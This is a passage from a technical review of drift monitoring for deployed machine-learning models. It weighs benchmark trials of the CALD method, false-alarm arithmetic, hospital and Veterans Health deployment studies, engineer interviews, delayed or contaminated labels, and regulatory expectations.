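| Alarm when | Silent on benign shifts | Alarm on harmful shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD's anchor loss falls | 50% | 80% |
| Confidence drops | 76% | 97% |
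| Both | 83% | 77% |

The confidence drop alone beats CALD both at detecting harmful shifts and at staying silent on benign ones. It is almost the same as Guillory and colleagues' difference of confidences and needs no retraining. Requiring both signals before raising an alarm increases silence on benign shifts by 7 points but reduces detection of harmful ones by 20 points. The confidence drop still fails on Bank, where it raised an alarm on every batch.

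The main table uses a different learning rate for each combination of dataset and network. The researchers chose each rate by comparing how the anchor loss developed on reference batches and on known shifted ones, which a lender could not do before a shift occurs. The 7% guarantee does not cover results obtained this way either. Fixing the rate at 0.001 lowered the average AUC by only 0.005, but individual results changed a lot. The AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.769 on CIFAR-10.1 with TabICL and rose from 0.675 to 0.999 on Camelyon17 with TabPFN.

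### Varying harm and distance separately

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether CALD responds to the harm a shift causes or to its size. In one experiment, they used artificial data with two features and two classes, and varied the severity of two shifts matched in size. Rotating the boundary between the classes made the model wrong more often, whereas moving the inputs along the boundary did not change its accuracy. CALD's AUC rose from 0.5 to 1 as the rotation grew. It stayed near 0.5 when the inputs moved 0.7 standard deviations along the boundary, but CALD raised alarms when they moved 2.1 or 7.1, so it separated the harmful shift from the harmless one only when the harmless one was small.

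The other experiment used Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which water birds usually appear over water and land birds over land. The researchers replaced a growing share of the deployment images with birds on the opposite background. Again, the AUC rose from 0.5 to 1 as accuracy fell. But this experiment does not show whether the AUC responded to harm or only to the distance between the distributions. If a share $\alpha$ of the images comes from the unusual group, the error gap, the total variation distance and MMD are all proportional to $\alpha$, so either distance would have followed the fall in accuracy just as well.

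Across datasets, a larger signal did not mean more harm. With TabPFN, the anchor loss fell below its reference level on both Diabetes and Camelyon17, but five times as far on Diabetes. Accuracy rose on Diabetes and dropped by 8.9 points on Camelyon17.

A further test on ten datasets changed either the labels or their frequencies. Reassigning the labels without changing the inputs cut accuracy by 52 to 98 points, but CALD's AUC stayed within 0.03 of its no-shift value on nine datasets. Changing the class frequencies barely affected accuracy, yet the AUC was at least 0.92 on seven datasets.

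### What an alarm is worth when most shifts are benign

Half the shifts in this trial are harmful, but a deployed model may meet far more benign ones. Let $\pi$ be the share of shifts that are harmful, and let $h$ and $b$ be the shares of harmful and benign shifts that set off an alarm. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm is correct is

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi h}{\pi h+(1-\pi)b}$$

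If a monitor always raises an alarm, $h$ and $b$ are both 1 and the result is just $\pi$. Its alarms contain no information.

Suppose 10 of every 100 shifts are harmful. The next table applies the average alarm rates from the main trial, weighting each shift equally.

| Monitor | Alarms on harmful shifts | Alarms on benign shifts | Total alarms per 100 shifts | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
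| Always raises an alarm | 100% | 100% | 100 | 10% |
| MMD | 94% | 83% | 84 | 11% |
| Average confidence | 95% | 55% | 59 | 16% |
| CALD, TabPFN | 77% | 53% | 56 | 14% |
| CALD, TabICL | 95% | 43% | 48 | 20% |

An MMD alarm raises the probability that a shift is harmful only from 10% to 11%. Even with CALD's better version, four out of five alarms are wrong. The monitor that responds only to drops in confidence would produce about 31 alarms in its separate test, and 31% of them would be correct.

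For at least half of the alarms to be correct here, $h$ must be at least nine times $b$. A monitor that catches 95% of harmful shifts could raise an alarm on no more than about 11% of benign ones. None of the monitors in the table comes close. They might do better in practice, because seven benign shifts are a small sample and several are extreme, such as training on men and testing on women. Everyday changes in a lender's applications may be too small to set off an alarm.

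Whether false alarms are acceptable depends on their cost. If checking a shift costs 1 unit and missing a harmful one costs 50, checking all 100 shifts costs 100 units, while checking none and missing the 10 harmful ones costs 500. Always raising an alarm is then much better than never raising one, but the lender could get the same benefit without computing a distance by labelling a sample after every shift.

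## Evidence from hospitals and production systems

Researchers choose the mix of harmful and benign shifts in a trial, but they do not control the shifts that occur once a model is in use. To study those, they either follow a deployed model or run real records from several sites or years through a fixed one. They compute the drift measures from the data a monitor would have had at the time, then compare them with the model's errors once the labels are available. The shifts are realistic and can include changes in $P(Y\mid X)$, but each study covers only a few, since a hospital rarely goes through more than one pandemic or one change of coding system in a decade.

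### One pathology model at two new hospitals

Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested PathGen-CLIP, which other researchers had trained on 1.6 million pairs of pathology images and texts. They ran the model unchanged on Camelyon17, the tumour dataset on which accuracy at familiar hospitals poorly predicts accuracy at new ones. Three hospitals with the same type of scanner supplied the reference data. The other two, sites 4 and 5, each used a different scanner.

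Guan and Zhou drew 20 random batches of 5,000 images from the reference hospitals and used their average distance from the full reference set as a baseline. They then divided the distance of each batch of new-hospital images from the reference set by this baseline to make the results easier to read. They measured performance by AUC, which here is the chance that a random tumour image gets a higher tumour score than a random normal one.

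| | Site 4 | Site 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, as a multiple of the baseline | about 130 | about 270 |
| MMD and Wasserstein distance, as multiples of the baseline | about 25 | about 25 |
| Change in confidence index | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |
| Change in AUC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.05 |

All the distances would have set off an alarm at both hospitals, and the Mahalanobis distance was twice as large at the hospital where the model did slightly better.

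The model's design explains how this can happen. It compares the embedding $z$ of an image with the embeddings of two phrases, one describing a tumour and one describing normal tissue. The probability of a tumour is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\, z\cdot(t_{\text{tumour}}-t_{\text{normal}})}}$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. The embedding has 512 dimensions, but only its position along the single direction $t_{\text{tumour}}-t_{\text{normal}}$ affects the prediction. A new scanner or stain can move the images a long way in the other directions without changing any diagnosis, and a distance on embeddings counts all of that movement. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, produced the extreme case by altering a chest X-ray classifier's embeddings without changing its outputs, which set off their embedding monitor every time.

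The confidence index uses only the outputs:

$$\mathrm{CDI}=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert p_i-0.5\rvert$$

The index is 0 when every prediction is 50% and 1 when every prediction is certain. At site 4, the probabilities for tumours and for normal tissue moved towards 50% and overlapped, so both the index and the AUC fell. At site 5, the two sets of probabilities stayed well apart.

The index gave the right direction at both sites but little indication of the size of the loss. It equals twice the average confidence, minus 1, so its fall at site 4 corresponds to a drop of only about 3 percentage points in average confidence. The difference-of-confidences method would have predicted an accuracy loss of about 3 points, which is almost certainly far too small for a fall of 0.25 in AUC. The index would also rise if the model became certain that every image showed a tumour.

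The study's 40 batches from new hospitals represent only two shifts. The 20 batches from site 4 contain 100,000 images drawn from a pool of 34,904, so they overlap heavily. A measure unrelated to error would have an even chance of ranking the two sites correctly. The drop in confidence was almost useless when Deng and colleagues ranked 45 tumour detectors at a new Camelyon17 hospital. The two sites are good evidence that a very large distance can be harmless, but much weaker evidence that confidence is a reliable substitute.

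The multiples also depend on batch size, because the baseline is pure sampling noise, which shrinks as batches grow. With batches four times as large, the baseline Mahalanobis distance would be about half as big, so the same hospital's multiple would roughly double.

### Chest X-rays and hospital deaths

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, replayed 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a Canadian hospital system. The classifier covered 14 findings, such as pneumonia. An MMD test compared samples of 500 images from different periods, using both image embeddings and the classifier's outputs. The test detected the start and end of the first wave of COVID-19, with a delay, but the classifier's average AUC barely changed.

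Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect drift. A hospital that mainly cares about errors could fault the drift test instead, because it raised an alarm when measured performance had not fallen. But an average over 14 findings can hide a drop in performance on one of them. In their simulated shifts between hospital sites, average scores changed by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings changed more. The labels also had no category for COVID-19, so they could not show whether the classifier handled the new disease sensibly.

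The simulated shifts also show that a detection threshold can be arbitrary. Adding 5% more patients aged 18 to 35 was enough for the test to detect a shift, but for patients over 65 the increase had to be 30%. AUC was stable under most of these changes. The test never came close to detecting an increase in the share of men when each sample had only 500 images.

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to 2020 to predict death in hospital within two weeks. They monitored for shifts with an MMD test on the model's outputs. When the test detected a shift, the model generally had a lower AUC, a lower area under the precision-recall curve, or both. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, and recall is the share of patients with the outcome whom the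 model flags.

One hospital changed how many BNP and D-dimer blood tests it ordered. The monitor detected both changes, and AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. The monitor did not detect a shift when two hospitals replaced their troponin test with a more sensitive one. It also detected no shift for the pandemic as a whole, but it detected one in April 2020 when comparing two-week windows.

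The monitor also detected a shift when a model moved from community hospitals to academic ones, but not when a model moved the other way. A symmetric distance on the raw inputs could not distinguish the two directions. The two directions involve different models, though, and their outputs can differ. In the move from community to academic hospitals, AUC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over. For younger patients, AUC rose by 0.07 but the area under the precision-recall curve fell by 0.26, so whether the shift harmed them depends on the metric.

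Subasri and colleagues also report that retraining the model after each detected shift raised its AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic. This figure is probably a misprint, because AUC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had an AUC of at most 0.56, and guessing gives 0.5.

In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) present drift as an early indicator of changes in performance. They trained mortality models on each year of a Boston hospital's records from 2008 to 2019 and tested every model on every year. They then grouped the years twice, once by how similar the data were and once by how the models performed. Both groupings split the years into an early block and a late one. The data changed between 2014 and 2015, and the recall of one type of model changed between 2013 and 2014. These dates are approximate because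 anonymisation had blurred them by up to a year. The likely cause is the hospital's switch in 2015 to ICD-10, a new system of diagnosis codes.

The reported p-values of 0.02 to 0.03 overstate the evidence because the test treats the twelve years as independent. If each series had a single break at a random point, the two breaks would fall within a year of each other 26% of the time. The study documents one event in which drift and loss occurred together, but it does not show that the drift came first.

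### Falling precision with an unchanged error rate

*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of a deployed model. It examines a risk score that the US Veterans Health Administration calculates for over 5 million patients, which estimates each patient's chance of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. The researchers applied one version of the score to the records for each December from 2016 to 2020 and counted the top tenth of patients by score as high-risk. The last column in the table gives the total of false positives and false negatives.

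| Date of score | Patients with the outcome | Precision of the high-risk flag | Patients misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 3.8% | 18.3% | 10.1% |
| December 2018 | 3.9% | 18.5% | 10.2% |
| December 2019 | 3.1% | 15.7% | 10.0% |
| December 2020 | 3.0% | 14.3% | 10.1% |

Between 2016 and 2020, 19 inputs shifted noticeably, including telehealth use, office visits, hospital admissions and several laboratory results. Precision fell by 4 points, which meant about 18,000 more false positives. But the overall error rate was the same in 2020 as in 2016, and AUC remained stable.

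The lower frequency of the outcome explains nearly all of the fall in precision. The flag always marks a tenth of patients, and in 2016 it caught 48.4% of those who later had the outcome. At the same catch rate, an outcome frequency of 3.0% gives a precision of $0.484\times0.030/0.10$, or about 14.5%, which is close to the actual figure. When Kolla and colleagues retrained the score without the inputs that had shifted, precision fell just as much, as one would expect if the lower frequency was the main cause.

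Most of the input shifts also came too late to give early warning of most of the fall in precision. They appeared between December 2019 and December 2020, but about two-thirds of the fall was already present in the scores from December 2019, whose outcomes ran to March 2020. The inputs to those scores predate the pandemic's effects on American hospitals.

Other deployment studies show the same dependence on the metric. *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* reports that the model's area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.881 to 0.777 as the evaluation window grew from one month to twelve. The paper attributes part of this to a drop in the denial rate from 44.8% to 33.0% of claims. The area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on that rate, fell by only 0.035.

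A model's AUC can also stay stable while its predictions get worse. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* followed a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit. Its AUC was 0.860 on its training data from 2016 and 2017 and averaged 0.875 from 2018 to 2023, while its average daily error in predicting the number of beds needed rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Some of this rise is unsurprising because the 0.04 was measured on the training data. But AUC can miss such errors because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. If a hospital forecasts beds by adding up admission probabilities, and each of 200 patients gets a probability that is 4 percentage points too high, the forecast is 8 beds too high but the ranking is unchanged.

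### Missing and late inputs

Which inputs a team monitors may matter more than which distance it uses. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical systems for 18 to 24 months after deployment in one large healthcare organisation. Nobody changed the models in that time. The table compares their performance before deployment and after the first six months of use.

| System predicts | Wait for the outcome | AUC | Calibration slope | Link with demographic shift | Link with missing inputs |
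|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 1–3 days | 0.82 to 0.78 | 1.01 to 0.71 | −0.05 | −0.42 |
| Sepsis | 3–14 days | 0.80 to 0.75 | 0.99 to 0.69 | −0.04 | −0.38 |
| A diagnosis | 2–8 weeks | 0.84 to 0.82 | 1.02 to 0.85 | −0.03 | −0.24 |
| Bad outcome after a scan | 7–30 days | 0.86 to 0.79 | 1.03 to 0.89 | −0.06 | −0.21 |

A calibration slope of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high predicted risks too high and low ones too low. The last two columns show standardised regression coefficients, which estimate how many standard deviations the slope changes when the indicator rises by one standard deviation.

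Loss of calibration was clearly related to missing inputs in all four systems, but had almost no relation to shifts in demographics. In the sepsis system, most of the newly missing inputs were recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and unfinished notes. Late data was also associated with worse calibration in three of the four systems. Kopanitsa reports that these signals changed before or alongside the loss of calibration, and that calibration usually worsened before AUC fell.

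Missing values are a change in the inputs, so this is evidence for some drift measures and against others. A distance that included the share of missing fields could have detected the problem, but one computed only on patients' age and sex would have missed it. The new diagnosis codes in Boston also changed how staff recorded patients, and the simulated failed join in the streaming service's data was a similar change.

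The evidence is still limited. Each system has only about two dozen monthly observations, and two series that each move steadily in one direction will correlate even if neither affects the other. Kopanitsa presents the results as associations and does not claim that missing data caused the decline.

In a smaller case, *From prediction to practice* spent 13 months running a model that predicts missed MRI appointments, without acting on its predictions. AUC was 0.61, down from 0.65 in validation. Prostate scans had risen from 2–3% of appointments to 5%, and the paper attributes part of the drop in AUC to such shifts, but nobody tested whether they caused it.

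### What engineers say about drift alerts

Companies have many more deployed models than hospitals do, but they publish fewer measurements, and most of the evidence from companies comes from interviews. For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) asked engineers how they run machine-learning systems. Nine described placing alerts on each feature and prediction. Engineers commonly complained that alerts went off while the model was performing adequately. When there were too many of these false alarms, engineers grew tired of them and silenced the alerts, and could then miss a real drop in performance.

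Some alerts occur by chance. A monitor that tests each of a model's 100 features daily at the 5% significance level produces five alerts a day on average when nothing has changed. Real but harmless shifts add more. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an earlier version of the interview paper, describes a company that was building a second model to filter the alerts from the first. In one engineer's example, the tool might show that an alert had fired 1,000 times and that staff had ignored it 45% of the time.

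Leest and colleagues write that practitioners use feature drift as a proxy for lost performance even though it correlates weakly with actual losses. They cite the interviews and their own earlier work on current practice, *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), but the interviews record engineers' experience and do not measure a correlation. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of research and industry publications, lists linking detected shifts to model and business outcomes as an open challenge. Ten of its sources report difficulty tracing the business impact of monitoring signals, and only three address it.

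*We used data drift signals to estimate model performance* tests directly whether a regression can predict a model's performance from data drift. It comes from NannyML, which sells monitoring software and so has a commercial interest in the answer. The company used American census records from 2015 to 2018, covering five prediction tasks in 50 states. After discarding weak models and small datasets, it had 580 combinations of dataset and model. It split each dataset into chunks of 2,000 people and computed several distances for each chunk to measure drift. It then fitted a regression on the earlier chunks to predict the model's AUC from these distances, and used it to predict AUC on the later chunks.

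The regressions did slightly worse than assuming that AUC had not changed. Two methods based on the model's calibrated confidence did best, and NannyML developed both.

The result agrees with the independent evidence from census data, where most large losses came from conditional shift. But the test made it difficult to predict losses from the distances. The regression had to learn a separate effect for each feature's distance, and some datasets may have had as few as four earlier chunks to learn from. Those chunks also came from a period with little drift, so they included few examples of harmful shift. A conversion from distances to losses might do better if it were fitted on many states with known losses.

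### Labels that come late or change with use

All these comparisons depend on the labels that eventually arrive, and in a working system those labels can also be misleading, partly because people act on the predictions. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients, of whom 60 would develop sepsis without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 early and prevent half of the cases. The records then show 30 cases among the 100 flagged patients, so the model's precision appears to be 30% instead of 60%, and it would appear even lower if treatment had prevented more cases.

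Kopanitsa raises this problem and recommends using missing and late data as early warnings, since staff can observe them before anyone acts on the prediction. This avoids the contaminated labels at first, but the hospital still needs labels to confirm that the model has deteriorated. The lender has a related problem because it sees repayment outcomes only for the applicants its model approved.

Labeling software can also drift. Kore and colleagues got their labels from a program that reads radiologists' reports. If radiologists changed how they wrote during the pandemic, the program's mistakes could have changed too, and the stable AUC would be weaker evidence that the model's performance held steady.

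Even correct labels give a misleading estimate of accuracy if the labelled sample doesn't represent current patients. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that checks a fixed quota of cases each month. Suppose the quota is 90 men and 10 women, and the model is right for 92% of men and 80% of women. The monthly check gives an accuracy of 90.8%. If the hospital's patients change to 10% men and 90% women, true accuracy falls to 81.2%, but the check still gives 90.8%. Measuring the shift between the quota's inputs and those of all current patients would reveal that the labelled sample is out of date, which is useful even if the measurement doesn't predict errors.

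### What regulators ask for

Recent clinical papers say that regulators want continued monitoring but have not settled how to do it. Kolla and colleagues write that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has advocated monitoring frameworks that track drift and its causes. They call for regular audits of clinical algorithms, similar to the surveillance that the FDA requires for drugs already on the market. The audits would cover measured performance, calibration, and shifts in the mix of patients, and regulators could set standards for how much drift is acceptable.

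Kopanitsa likewise reports that regulators emphasise ongoing monitoring of medical AI, but finds that existing frameworks give limited guidance on detecting a decline in performance when labels are late, incomplete or influenced by the model. Neither paper describes a regulator that accepts input drift as a substitute for measured performance. Kopanitsa proposes using operational signals to start an investigation and delayed outcomes to confirm the damage.

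Subasri and colleagues note that the rules for systems that keep learning do not clearly define which parts may change after authorisation. A hospital that retrains its model whenever a monitor detects drift could therefore face regulatory as well as technical questions.

### Which cases become studies

The published cases are not a random sample of deployments. Researchers are more likely to write up a dramatic shift at a hospital or a serious model failure than a year in which the inputs barely changed and the model kept working. Companies may also prefer not to publish failures, and a monitoring vendor has little reason to publish a test in which its own product does worse than the alternatives.

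The studies' entry rules can also skew the sample. Kopanitsa excluded systems whose owners retrained them or changed their thresholds during the study. This was necessary to observe an unchanged model, but it removed the systems whose owners noticed a problem and fixed it. The remaining systems could be unusually stable or unusually neglected, and the study does not show which.

This selection most affects estimates of how often an alarm is correct. At the alarm rates from the earlier trial, 11% of MMD alarms are correct if a tenth of all shifts are harmful, and 53% are correct if half are. To find the true share, a hospital or company would have to record every shift its monitors detected, label a sample after each one, and publish the uneventful results along with the failures.
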